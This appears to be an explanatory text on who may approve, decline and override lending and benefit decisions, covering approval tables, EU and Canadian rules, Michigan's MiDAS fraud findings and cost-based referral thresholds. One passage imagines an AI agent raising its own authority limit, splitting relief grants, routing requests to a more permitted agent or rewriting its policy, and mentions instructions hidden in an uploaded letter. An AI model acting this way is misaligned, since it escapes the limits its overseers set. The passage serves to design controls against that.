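A lender can record in a table who may propose, approve, carry out and override each decision. The example below is for a consumer lender, and a bank with different products or under different laws would fill in some cells differently.

| Outcome | Propose | Approve | Carry out | Override | Monitor |
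|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a loan | Credit model and cut-offs | Software up to a set amount if the loan is clearly affordable; otherwise an underwriter | Payment software, once the contract is signed | Underwriter, until the money is paid | Risk team tracks defaults and hardship |
| Decline a loan | Credit model or policy rule | Software for a clear rule failure; otherwise an underwriter | Notice software | Senior underwriter who did not decide the case | Quality team re-examines a sample of declines |
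| Cut a credit limit | Model that detects rising risk | Credit officer | Card software, after notice where possible | Team leader, who can restore the limit the same day | Risk team compares losses avoided with complaints |
| Close an account | Fraud or compliance system | Two people from different teams | Account software, after the notice period | Senior manager outside both teams | Internal audit |
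| Grant payment relief | Customer, adviser or AI agent | Software within standard terms; hardship adviser beyond them | Loan-servicing software | Hardship adviser | Quality team checks refusals and later missed payments |

Carrying out a decision is the easiest step to automate because the outcome is already settled. The payment software should still block any payment that lacks a valid approval. Otherwise, anyone with access to the software could make a payment without approval.

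The table's rows differ because the decisions have different consequences. Payment relief, such as three months of reduced instalments, is usually worth giving quickly, and a bank can often correct a mistake by changing the repayment plan later, though relief still costs money if interest keeps accruing. An account closure can stop a customer's salary from arriving, so the table requires two people. Emergencies need a separate rule. If a card appears stolen, software may have to freeze it within seconds, so the table would let the software impose a short freeze but not close the account.

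### Limits, second signatures and an agent's permissions

Banks usually cap the amount an employee may approve alone. This cap, called a delegated authority limit, might be €25,000 for an underwriter and €100,000 for her manager, with a committee deciding on larger amounts. The limit should apply to the total the customer owes, because otherwise an underwriter could approve €60,000 by splitting it into three loans of €20,000.

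Software needs a limit on total volume as well as on each loan. An underwriter who misunderstands a rule might approve 20 bad loans in a morning, while a system with the same error could approve 5,000 loans of €8,000, or €40 million in total, each well within the per-loan limit. A daily cap stops the system when total approvals reach it, and a check for unusual rises in approvals can stop it sooner.

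Two-person approval, often called the four-eyes principle, requires a second person to agree before an outcome takes effect. Two reviewers who each independently miss 10% of bad cases will together miss about 1%, but they will still miss 10% if the second signs whenever the first has signed. Aghion and Tirole's analysis suggests why such deference is common, since the second approver usually knows less about the case and has good reason to trust the first. The bank can counter this by asking the second approver to record a view before seeing the first approver's. Two copies of the same language model are a poor substitute for two reviewers because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

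An AI agent that can operate other software may be able to change the limits on its own authority. Suppose a bank lets an agent grant payment relief of up to three months, but the agent's login also allows it to edit the table that stores this limit. The agent could then raise the limit and approve longer relief itself, which in Fama and Jensen's terms would be ratifying its own proposals.

An AI agent could also get round a limit on the relief it may grant less directly. It might grant three months of relief twice, pass the request to another agent with wider permissions, or rewrite the policy document it takes instructions from. An agent told to resolve as many hardship cases as possible may do this without any bad motive, because it treats the limit as an obstacle. A customer can also hide an instruction in an uploaded letter, and a language model may follow it.

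The safest arrangement is to store the agent's limits in a separate system that the agent cannot change. The agent can ask for more authority, but only someone who is not measured on its output can grant it, and only for a stated purpose and period. A rigid limit could stop the agent from helping in an emergency, such as a flood that puts thousands of borrowers out of work, so the bank can approve an emergency rule in advance. The agent may also be free to narrow its own powers, for example by pausing when its results look wrong, because a pause leaves the decision to people.

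### What makes an action high-impact

The right column entries depend on how much the outcome matters to the customer. Four considerations help to identify a high-impact action.

Severity is how much the person affected loses relative to what she has. A €500 cut in a credit limit is trivial for a customer with savings, but it may stop another from buying food before payday. Reversibility is whether a later correction would restore her position. A bank can reopen a mortgage application in a minute, but it can't bring back the flat she lost while waiting. Speed is how soon the harm arrives compared with how soon anyone could intervene. If a claimant's benefit stops on Thursday, her rent is due on Friday and the agency takes three weeks to answer a complaint, the right to complain will not protect her. Available alternatives are what else she can do, such as applying to another lender.

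One very bad answer should be enough to treat an action as high-impact, so averaging the four would be a mistake. For example, stopping a benefit may seem fully reversible because the agency can repay every euro, but it can still lead to an eviction.

The number of people affected is separate from how much each person is harmed. Overcharging 100,000 customers by €2 each does little harm to any of them. The number affected is a good reason for a bank to monitor the system closely, but not to require an underwriter to approve each €2 charge.

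### How the law draws the line

Under the EU and UK rules on automated decisions, the test is whether a decision has a "legal or similarly significant" effect on the person. That depends on the circumstances, so a cut to a credit limit can meet the test for one customer and not for another. The test matches actual harm fairly closely, but a bank that cuts 50,000 limits in a night can't easily tell which customers will be badly hurt.

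The EU AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on systems with certain intended uses, which it calls high-risk. The list in Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to Recital 58, the credit systems are included because they determine people's access to money or essential services.

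These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules generally cover a system already in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 could avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

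A system can still be high-risk when a person approves its output. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which gives examples for this part of the annex, classifies a system as high-risk even if it only recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. The same applies to a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if a case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A tool that summarises medical reports can be exempt if the handler must review the relevant information before deciding. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and a court could read the annex differently.

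Some serious outcomes fall outside the list. The European Commission excludes systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid but includes those that assess risk or set prices for the same insurance. A wrongly refused claim for surgery can hurt a patient far more than a slightly higher premium. The Commission also excludes systems used solely to monitor a bank's credit exposure after it has lent. A bank that uses such a system to cut an individual customer's limit is probably evaluating her creditworthiness again, and would then find it hard to rely on the exclusion. Closing an account on suspicion of fraud seems to fall outside the credit entry.

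Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments and not to banks, grades impact in four levels. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system. The directive describes the levels by the size of the effects on matters such as people's rights, health and economic interests, and by how lasting those effects are:

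| Level | Typical effects | May the system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Moderate; likely to be reversible and short-term | Yes |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | No, a person must make the final decision |

Of the three approaches, Canada's is the most useful for designing a table of decision rights because the level determines who may approve. Its weakness is that the level descriptions pair severe effects with lasting ones. A two-week loss of benefit income is short-term and easy to repay, which suggests level II, but it can be disastrous for someone with no savings. The descriptions also cover speed and alternatives in less detail than reversibility.

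Canada assigns the level to the system, and Annex III also classifies whole systems. The same classification therefore covers accepted and refused applicants, though only those refused are likely to complain.

### Should software be allowed to approve but not to decline?

Many people would treat the two applicants differently. California already does this for some health insurance decisions. Under its Senate Bill 1120, only a licensed clinician may refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary.

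1. A decline can seriously harm the applicant, while an approval gives her what she asked for.
2. Before an organisation seriously harms someone, a person should consider whether the case has features that the system missed.
3. The main risk of a wrong approval falls on the lender, which is free to accept it.
4. So software may approve alone, but only a person may decline.

The second premise is plausible because a lender rarely finds out which of its declines were wrong. A person who reviews the file before the decision may be the only one who could notice the mistake.

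Unaffordable loans count against the first and third premises. An €8,000 loan over four years at 9% costs about €199 a month. If the borrower has €150 left after rent and food, approval leads her towards missed payments and debt collectors. She asked for the loan, but she may not have known what the bank could work out from her accounts. Defenders of the argument can reply that software should approve only loans that pass a strict affordability check. That narrower rule survives the objection, but they would have to accept that approvals can be high-impact too. They would also have to decide how to classify partial approvals. For example, an offer of €3,000 at 20% to someone who needs €8,000 is closer to a decline.

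Delay can also do harm. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and would decline 400. At 15 minutes each, reviewing those declines would take 100 hours, or a seven-hour day for about 14 underwriters. An applicant who waits a week for a review that doesn't change the decision gains nothing, and could have applied elsewhere the same day if refused immediately. The lender could immediately refuse applications that plainly fail a fixed rule, such as a minimum age, and send the remaining declines to people. Delay is much less of a problem when an agency is deciding whether to stop a benefit, because it can keep paying while a caseworker reviews the case. This costs the agency money but doesn't harm the claimant unless she later has to repay it.

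The required person may also do very little. An underwriter who gets two minutes per decline has formal authority but hardly any real authority. The rule could even leave the applicant worse off in the EU, because the bank will argue that a person decided and that she has therefore lost her rights under Article 22. People also have faults of their own. One financial researcher told Züger and colleagues about a lender that would turn down a consumer loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even though everything looked good. The rule calls for genuine review, so a bank that provides a token one is breaking it, but a lender facing 100 hours of work a day has a strong incentive to do so anyway. The field studies address whether even careful reviewers improve on the model.

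The objections to the rule are strongest for small loans, where applicants can go to other lenders and speed is valuable. They are much weaker when an organisation takes away something a customer already has or refuses something she is owed, because she often has nowhere else to go and the organisation can usually wait. It is therefore better to base the rule on the impact of the action. A person should approve an account closure, a benefit stoppage or a large loan that the borrower can barely afford, while software can decline a €500 credit card application if the applicant can easily get a person to review the decision.

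### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' records. For almost two years, the system could issue fraud findings against claimants without any employee examining their cases, a far greater power than declining applications.

When the records did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to respond. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking because they were no longer claiming. If she did not answer, or the system treated her answer as unsatisfactory, it issued a finding of fraud. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their amount, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

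Some of the mismatches arose because MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across every week of that quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks for which she had truthfully reported no earnings.

The state later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the system had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 findings made with some human involvement, and 44% of those were wrong. The lower error rate doesn't show how much the employees helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases and "some involvement" could mean very little. Still, adding a person was not enough to make the findings reliable.

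The table of rights shows where controls were missing. MiDAS proposed the finding, approved it and started carrying it out, so nothing separated decision management from ratification. The only way to override the finding was to appeal, which was little use to a claimant who did not know about it until she found money missing from her pay. Monitoring came too late to prevent the harm. A caseworker with the right to approve findings and enough time to phone the claimant could have asked her which weeks she had worked.

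A MiDAS fraud finding was high-impact on every consideration. The penalties were severe, collection could begin before a claimant understood what had happened, and no other agency could take over the claim. Refunds could not undo the bankruptcies some claimants had already gone through. A fraud finding with such penalties would clearly count as a legal effect under the GDPR, and Canada's descriptions point to at least level III, where a person must make the final decision. It is less certain whether the AI Act would cover MiDAS. Annex III covers systems used to reclaim benefits, but the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, and MiDAS may have been that kind of software.

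Michigan's legislature later barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee or agent must now examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional.

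## Setting the thresholds that send cases to a person

Michigan now requires a person to examine the facts before the agency finds fraud, but a lender with thousands of applications usually has to choose which ones a person reviews. If it chooses by score, where it should set the two cut-offs of the referral band depends on what each kind of mistake costs, what a review costs and how often the reviewer is right.

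### The cut-off without a reviewer

Start with a bank that has no underwriters and must approve or decline each applicant by score alone. It gains $G$ if it lends to someone who repays and loses $L$ if it lends to someone who defaults. If it declines, it gains and loses nothing. For an applicant with default probability $p$, the bank's expected profit from approval is

$$(1-p)G - pL$$

The bank should approve if this is positive, which means

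$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose the bank earns €300 on a car loan that the borrower repays. If she defaults, it loses €2,700 on average, after counting what she has paid back. The cut-off is then 300/(300 + 2,700), or 10%. One default cancels the profit on nine good loans, so the bank breaks even when one borrower in ten defaults.

The bank will therefore decline an applicant at 12%, although she has an 88% chance of repaying. If the scores are accurate, 88 of every 100 refusals at that score are wrong declines. Elkan (2001) derives the general version of this cut-off in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and gives a similar example, in which it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate because fraud, though rare, costs much more than an annoyed customer.

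The cut-off depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $G$, so it stays at 10% if both double. A higher interest rate raises $G$ alone, so a bank can have a different cut-off for each product. At $G = 600$ the cut-off would be 18%, although the larger instalments may also make default more likely.

Elkan warns about a bookkeeping mistake in such calculations. A well-known German credit dataset assigns costs of 5 to approving a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a bank that refuses someone has the same amount of cash whether or not she would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same entry. The mistake distorts the bank's total profit in that table but leaves the cut-off at one in six. Other versions of the mistake can also move the cut-off. If a bank counts the same €300 twice, as income from a good loan and as a penalty for a wrong decline, its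 cut-off rises from 10% to 18%.

### The referral band

Now suppose the bank can pay $c$ for an underwriter to review an application. She approves good borrowers with probability $t$ and declines defaulters with probability $s$. Assume for the moment that both are the same at every score. The expected profit from referring the applicant to her is

$$(1-p)tG - p(1-s)L - c$$

Referral is better than automatic approval if

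$$p > \frac{c+(1-t)G}{sL+(1-t)G}$$

and better than automatic refusal if

$$p < \frac{tG-c}{tG+(1-s)L}$$

The referral band lies between these two values. If a review costs €40 and the underwriter approves 80% of good borrowers and declines 50% of defaulters, the band runs from 7.1% to 12.6%. The table shows the expected profit at different scores, where declining always gives €0.

| Default probability | Approve automatically | Refer to the underwriter | Best choice |
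|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €210 | €152 | Approve |
| 6% | €120 | €105 | Approve |
| 8% | €60 | €73 | Refer |
| 10% | €0 | €41 | Refer |
| 12% | −€60 | €9 | Refer |
| 16% | −€180 | −€54 | Decline |

The car-loan applicant with a score of 6% went to an underwriter because her bank's cut-offs were 4% and 10%. With the figures above, software would approve her, because the €40 cost of a review and the one-in-five risk of turning away a good borrower would outweigh the benefit of the few defaults it prevented. An applicant at 12%, whom that bank refused automatically, would get a review.

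With a perfect reviewer ($t = s = 1$) at the same price, the band widens to between 1.5% and 86.7%, which covers nearly every applicant. Outside that band, even a perfect reviewer costs more than she gains the bank. At a default risk of 1%, she saves the bank €27 on average but costs €40. At 90%, she has a one-in-ten chance of finding a good borrower worth €300, so she earns the bank €30 on average, still less than her €40 cost.

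If an underwriter approves 70% of good borrowers and stops 40% of defaulters, no range of scores is worth sending to her. The formulas give a lower limit of 11.1%, which is above the upper limit of 9.3%, so no score qualifies for review. The bank would do better to use the single cut-off of 10% and save the cost of her reviews.

A shortcut tells the bank in advance whether a band exists. Review adds most at the single cut-off, where approving and declining are both worth nothing. At that score it pays for itself only if

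$$(t+s-1)\,\frac{GL}{G+L} > c$$

The factor $t+s-1$ measures how much better the reviewer is than chance. Someone who approves 70% of files at random has $t = 0.7$ and $s = 0.3$, so the factor is zero. For these loans the fraction is €270, so the first underwriter's reviews are worth up to €81 each and the second's up to €27. A fairly small drop in accuracy is enough to make review unprofitable for the bank, though the law may still require the bank to offer it.

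Loan size also matters because a review costs about the same for a small loan as for a large one. On a loan a tenth the size, with $G = 30$ and $L = 270$, even a perfect reviewer adds at most €27, so the bank would never pay €40 for a review. On a loan ten times the size, the first underwriter's band widens to between 4.5% and 14.8%. This is probably one reason the banks in the ECB workshops automated small retail loans and left other credit decisions to people. It also means that people who borrow small sums, often because they have little money, are the least likely to have a person review their file.

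A bank has to estimate $t$ and $s$ without ever learning whether the applicants its underwriter declined would have repaid. It can do this if its scores are accurate. Suppose she reviews 1,000 applicants who all have a score of 10%, which implies 100 future defaulters. She approves 770 applicants, and 50 of them default. She therefore stopped the other 50 defaulters, so $s = 0.5$. She also approved 720 of the 900 good borrowers, so $t = 0.8$.

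Scores that overstate risk make the underwriter look better than she is. If the true default rate in the group was 8%, there were only 80 defaulters and she stopped 30 of them, so $s$ is 0.375 and $t$ is about 0.78. Her reviews are then worth at most €43, barely more than they cost.

### Counting the customer's own loss

The calculation so far covers only the bank's money. An applicant whom the bank wrongly declines also loses money, perhaps €200 in extra interest at a more expensive lender. If $H$ is that loss, lending to a good borrower is worth $G+H$ to her and the bank together, so $G+H$ replaces $G$ in all the formulas. With $H = 200$, the single cut-off rises from 10% to 15.6%, and the first underwriter's band becomes 9.7% to 20.6%.

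An applicant at 8% would then get an automatic approval instead of a review, and an applicant at 16% would get a review instead of an automatic refusal. But the bank can expect to lose about €86 on each applicant it refers at 18%, and its shareholders or its other borrowers will have to cover that loss.

Someone has to choose $H$. An analyst who tunes a cut-off for profit has set $H$ to zero, often without anyone discussing it. An individual underwriter is a poor choice, because she would in effect use different figures for applicants she liked and disliked. Management knows the product and has the authority to decide, but every euro it adds to $H$ reduces the bank's profit. A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it knows less about each product and could push lenders into making loans that people can't repay.

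Counting only wrong declines would be one-sided because, as that last danger shows, default harms the borrower too. If default costs her €1,800, adding that sum to $L$ brings the single cut-off back to exactly 10%. Concern for customers therefore doesn't automatically favour more lending, and whoever chooses $H$ should also have to estimate the harm from default in euros.

For consumer loans, it seems reasonable for management to set both figures for each product and write down its reasons, so that a regulator can question them. A separate figure for each applicant would be more accurate in principle, because a wrong decline does more harm to someone who has no other lender. But the bank would have to find out how badly each applicant needed the loan, and could then use this to charge them more. In a public agency, the legislature is better placed to decide how many overpayments are worth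 accepting to avoid one wrongful refusal, because claimants can't go to another agency.

An insurer can't set a sensible cut-off for claims from its own figures alone. Paying a valid claim of €3,000 leaves it €3,000 worse off than refusing, so $G$ is negative, and a formula based on profit alone would have it refuse everybody. The missing cost of refusing valid claims has to come from contract law, regulators and the fear of losing customers. An upper cut-off on a fraud score also has no good use, because a high score alone can't justify refusing a claim. The insurer can use a lower cut-off to decide which claims to pay at once, and have people check the rest.

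### Chow's reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. Engineers call this the reject option. In lending, it would mean that the machine leaves the case undecided, so the applicant might still get the loan.

In the cost model that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces to Chow, the machine abstains when the expected loss from answering is greater than the cost of a rejection. If every wrong answer costs 1 and every rejection costs $c$, a machine choosing between two outcomes should abstain when $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$. The band disappears once $c$ reaches one half, because a coin toss has an expected cost of one half, which is then no more than the cost of a rejection. The perfect reviewer's band is the same when $G$ and $L$ both equal 1.

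Chow also showed how errors fall as rejections (here, referrals to a person) rise, and that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. A bank knows how many cases it would refer at each threshold long before it knows who will default, so this would be a useful early check, but only if the probabilities are right.

Chow's cost of rejection is fixed, which assumes that whoever receives the case handles easy and hard ones equally well. But an underwriter may judge some kinds of applicant better than others. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a study of small-business lending, notes that many lenders still rely on loan officers, particularly when "soft information" about the borrower is important. Soft information is knowledge that is hard to put in a database, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business.

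Suppose the bank's underwriter is good at judging self-employed applicants ($t = 0.9$, $s = 0.7$) and worse with salaried ones ($t = 0.7$, $s = 0.4$). The bank should send her self-employed applicants with scores from 3.6% to 21.3% and no salaried applicants. If the two groups were equal in size and the bank used her average accuracy across them, it would send her everyone with a score between 6.5% and 13.7%. It would then pay for salaried reviews that aren't worth their cost, and automatically refuse self-employed applicants with a score of 15%, even though she could have judged them well.

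### Learning to defer

The bank in that example knew which applicants its underwriter judged well. In an approach called learning to defer, a system learns this from past cases and predicts which new ones a person will judge better than it would. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced this problem by including the human expert's decisions in the loss function that the system minimises.

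The training data contain each case's details, its true outcome and the person's decision. The system learns both a prediction and a rule for who should decide. Training penalizes it for its own mistakes on cases it keeps, and for the person's mistakes and the time she spends on cases it hands over. It should therefore keep the kinds of cases she often gets wrong, even if its own prediction is uncertain, and hand over those she nearly always gets right.

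This total cost is hard to minimise directly, because it jumps whenever a case switches from one decision-maker to the other. Researchers therefore train the system on a substitute that is easier to minimise, called a surrogate loss. Much of the theory is about proving that, with enough data, minimising the substitute also leads to the best rule for the original problem.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) compares two designs for models that can abstain from making a prediction. The first treats "abstain" as an extra answer that competes with the others on score, while the second uses a separate function to decide when to abstain. In a simple example from the paper, the second design handles the problem easily, but the first needs more complex scoring functions to solve it. This suggests that a bank's score for default risk may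 not be the best guide to which cases need review.

Training is also expensive, because someone has to collect the experts' judgments. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) therefore limits how often the system can query an expert's costs while it learns. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lets the system choose both which expert receives the case and what advice that expert gets.

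*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes over time, and cites a method from the same year that accounts for fatigue. If the first underwriter tires after lunch, even a modest drop in accuracy to the second underwriter's level would eliminate her referral band for the afternoon. A system trained on her morning decisions would still send her files. To notice such changes, a bank could start by recording how long each review takes, as *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* did using timestamps from about 146,000 retail loans at a large Chinese bank.

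A further difficulty in lending is that the method needs to compare the person's decision with the true outcome, but a bank sees repayment only for loans it made and underwriters' decisions only for cases it referred. To fill the gaps, it would have to send underwriters a random sample of files across the full range of scores, approve some applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. A bank without such data could instead base its referral band on a few openly stated numbers, which is cruder but easier to check.

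### Scores that are accurate in order but wrong in size

The formulas treat a score of 10% as a real 10% chance of default. A model whose scores match observed frequencies is calibrated. Many models rank applicants correctly without being calibrated. Elkan describes the naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that tends to rank cases correctly but usually gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He advises finding the right threshold from the data instead of using the theoretical one.

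For a long time, lenders only needed scores that ranked loans correctly, because they set their cut-offs using the share of good and bad loans they had seen at each score. A bank that calculates its cut-offs from costs needs accurate probabilities.

Calibration can also disappear when the economy changes. Suppose a bank trains its model when 5% of borrowers default, and a recession raises the rate to 8%. If the recession changes only the number of defaulters and not what each type of borrower looks like, the bank can correct its scores with a formula from Elkan. In terms of odds it is

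$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the old default rate, $b'$ the new one and $p'$ the corrected score. An applicant at 6% really has a risk of 9.5%, so she belongs in the referral band. The bank can correct every score, or leave the scores alone and lower its cut-offs from 7.1% and 12.6% to 4.4% and 8.0%. If it does neither, it will automatically approve people it should review and review people it should refuse.

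An average measure of calibration can hide a problem near a cut-off. A model may be accurate for the many applicants at 2% and badly wrong for the few around 7%, where the bank's decision depends on the estimate. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes Cutoff Calibration Error, which checks calibration over intervals of predicted probability. "Testable" means data can reveal the error, and "actionable" means a good result gives some assurance about decisions made with the scores. For the example bank, the intervals around 7.1% and 12.6% deserve the closest look.

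*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares two ways to deal with miscalibrated scores, using a model called Laya. The first refits the scores and applies one cut-off to every case. The second leaves the scores unchanged and gives each group of cases its own cut-off. The test assigned a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and some fraction of that to a human review. Letting the model answer everything would have produced an average loss of 0.306 per item. Each method reduced the loss by up to 0.028 per item compared with a single cut-off on the original scores. They performed almost equally because refitting changes the scores without reordering the cases within a group. A lender would probably find the first method easier to run, since it has only one cut-off to approve and explain.

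*Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class does better. The paper's test used remote-sensing images, so it provides little direct evidence about loans. But the finding supports adjusting the lower and upper cut-offs separately as results come in, even though the same formulas produced both.

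A lender can check a model's calibration only on applicants it has lent to. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which builds a credit model for small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements, notes that a model trained only on approved applicants has no evidence about rejected ones and may understate risk. It then scores the rejected applicants with the model, finds none in the low-risk category, and takes this as a sign that the earlier refusals were sound. This check is partly circular because the model was trained without repayment outcomes for rejected applicants. Its scores are consistent with the earlier underwriting, but both could be wrong about the same people.

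### Uneven errors between groups

Even perfectly calibrated scores can lead a bank to decline a larger share of good borrowers in one group than in another. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and every applicant has a predicted default risk of either 5% or 20%. The risk is 20% for 200 people in the first group and 500 in the second. A bank that declines anyone above 10% refuses all of these people, although 80% of them would have repaid. It therefore refuses 160 of the first group's 920 good borrowers (17%) and 400 of the second group's 875 (46%).

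A more lenient threshold for the second group would narrow the gap, but US law prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex. Better data might help more, if it separated the good borrowers at 20% from the rest. An underwriter's review can also identify some of these good borrowers. When the customer's loss is included, the referral band reaches 20.6%, so everyone at 20% would go to the underwriter. If she approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups, wrong declines fall to about 3% in the first group and about 9% in the second.

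She may not be equally accurate in both groups. If she understands the second group's jobs or family finances less well, she will turn away more of its good borrowers, and the gap will widen again. A system that learns to defer could make this worse. Her reviews would be less useful for the second group, so the system would send her fewer of that group's files, and more of those applicants would get an automatic refusal. A bank should compare $t$ and $s$ across groups before it lets a system choose who gets a review.

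### Confident scores on unfamiliar applicants

A referral band catches applicants whose estimated risk is in the middle, but not those whose estimate is unreliable. Two applicants may both score 3%, even though one resembles 10,000 past borrowers who nearly all repaid and the other resembles no one in the model's training data. The second might have moved from abroad last month, or earn his living in a way that didn't exist when the bank collected that data.

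A tree-based model sorts every applicant into one of the groups it formed in training, so even an applicant unlike any it was trained on gets an ordinary-looking score. Software approves him at 3% or refuses him at 30%, and the underwriter never sees the file. Moving the cut-offs won't solve this, because the score doesn't measure how unusual the applicant is. The bank needs a separate check for unusual cases, as one of the triggers that send a file to a person regardless of its score.

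### Personalised thresholds for loan officers

Thresholds can also determine what the underwriter sees once she has the file. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with 149 American loan specialists, who judged real applications with known repayment outcomes. Each specialist worked without AI, with the model's exact estimate of the chance of repayment, and with a message on whether that estimate was above or below 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned the same bonus for a correct approval as for a correct refusal, so $G$ and $L$ were in effect equal, which puts the single cut-off at 50%.

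The specialists were right 74% of the time with the 50% message, 4 percentage points more than with the exact estimate and 6 points more than without AI. With the 30% and 70% messages, they were about as accurate as without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong think the specialists gave too much weight to their own impressions. The message "above 50%" is the same for an applicant at 51% as for one at 99%, which makes people more willing to follow the model on borderline cases. The model alone would have been right 82% of the time, but in this experiment it had all the information the specialists had. A vaguer message could do harm if the underwriter has information the model lacks.

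The approach also has a theoretical limit. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows that coarser information can sometimes correct a biased decision-maker without loss. But the bias is hardest to correct in decisions where the information is most valuable.

The message may even determine whether anyone reviews the case. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a supplier that sends advice to a decision-maker, who can pay to look into the case further. Both bear part of the loss from mistakes. The supplier does best to design its messages around the points at which the decision-maker would start or stop reviewing, and it may send the same message for cases on opposite sides of the cut-off. A bank that buys a system that shows only "approve", "refer" or "decline" may therefore have let the vendor choose its referral band.

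Loan specialists varied widely in how they used the model, so Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated the best threshold for each one from past decisions. About 55% of the specialists would keep the 50% message, 30% would switch to the 70% message and 15% to the 30% message. Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted that assigning thresholds individually would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points on average. The prediction relies on only ten decisions per person under each condition, which is little evidence for choosing an individual's threshold.

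In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a trial to test it on 200 to 300 loan specialists. In the first stage, each participant tries five kinds of signal. In the second, half get personal thresholds, a quarter get the general threshold from the theory, and a quarter get a signal that performed well across all participants in the first stage. The main outcome is the share of correct decisions. The trial was due to end in June 2025. Its registry entry, last updated on 31 May 2025, lists it as ongoing and contains no results, so the 2.5-point gain is still a prediction.

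Even if the trial succeeded, a bank would have another reason to hesitate, because personal thresholds would make an applicant's chance of approval depend partly on which underwriter reviewed her file. If she had a 60% chance of repaying, one underwriter could be told, truthfully, that she is "above 50%", and another, just as truthfully, that she is "below 70%".

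## Exceptions, overrides and the review queue

The referral band misses applicants whose scores look clear-cut but are unreliable, for instance because software misread a payslip. So a lender also needs exceptions, which are cases it sends to a person, or decides outside the normal rule, for a reason other than the score.

### Reasons to refer a case whatever its score

| Reason | Example | What the reviewer does |
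|---|---|---|
| Conflicting data | The payslip shows €2,400 a month and the bank statement €1,900 | Finds out which figure is right |
| Missing documents | A self-employed applicant has no tax return for last year | Decides whether other evidence will do |
| Suspected fraud | Three applications give the same phone number | Checks whether the applicants are a family or a fraud ring |
| Signs of vulnerability | The applicant's son answers every question for her | Speaks to her alone and checks that she wants the loan |
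| A case unlike the training data | The applicant moved from abroad last month | Looks at foreign bank records |
| A large sum | She asks for €60,000 at a bank that usually lends €8,000 | Examines affordability in detail |
| A policy conflict | One rule requires a year in the same job, and another exempts parents returning from leave | Decides which rule applies and reports the conflict |
| A random sample | A computer picks 200 of the month's automatic decisions | Decides each case afresh |

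The bank has to check for conflicting data before the automatic outcome takes effect, because conflicts make the score unreliable. The check also needs a tolerance, because underwriters who receive every €5 discrepancy will soon stop looking carefully at any of them. If a document is missing, software can request it and refer the case only if the applicant can't supply it. Applicants who show signs of vulnerability need more care, and the bank should make sure those signs don't become an unofficial ground for refusal.

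### Why the sample has to be random

Suppose a bank automatically decides 8,800 of its 10,000 monthly applications and refers the 1,200 doubtful ones to underwriters. If the underwriters find mistakes in 15% of the referred files, the bank still knows very little about mistakes in the other 8,800, because the doubtful files are not a representative sample.

Other sources of information have similar gaps. A refused applicant may never learn that the bank misread her salary, so she doesn't complain. The bank learns nothing about refusals from missed payments. Extra rules that search the automatic decisions for mistakes will find only the kinds that somebody anticipated.

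In a random sample, every automatic decision has the same chance of selection, so even unforeseen mistakes appear in the sample at about the rate they occur overall. If reviewers find mistakes in six of 200 sampled files, the best estimate is 3%, or 264 of the 8,800. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 6%, or roughly 100 to 560 files. Even if reviewers found no mistakes in the sample, the error rate could still be 1.5%.

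Like a second approver, the reviewer should record her own decision before she sees the software's. She can then find a misread salary or a misapplied rule, though she can't tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Accept, refer and downgrade in US mortgages

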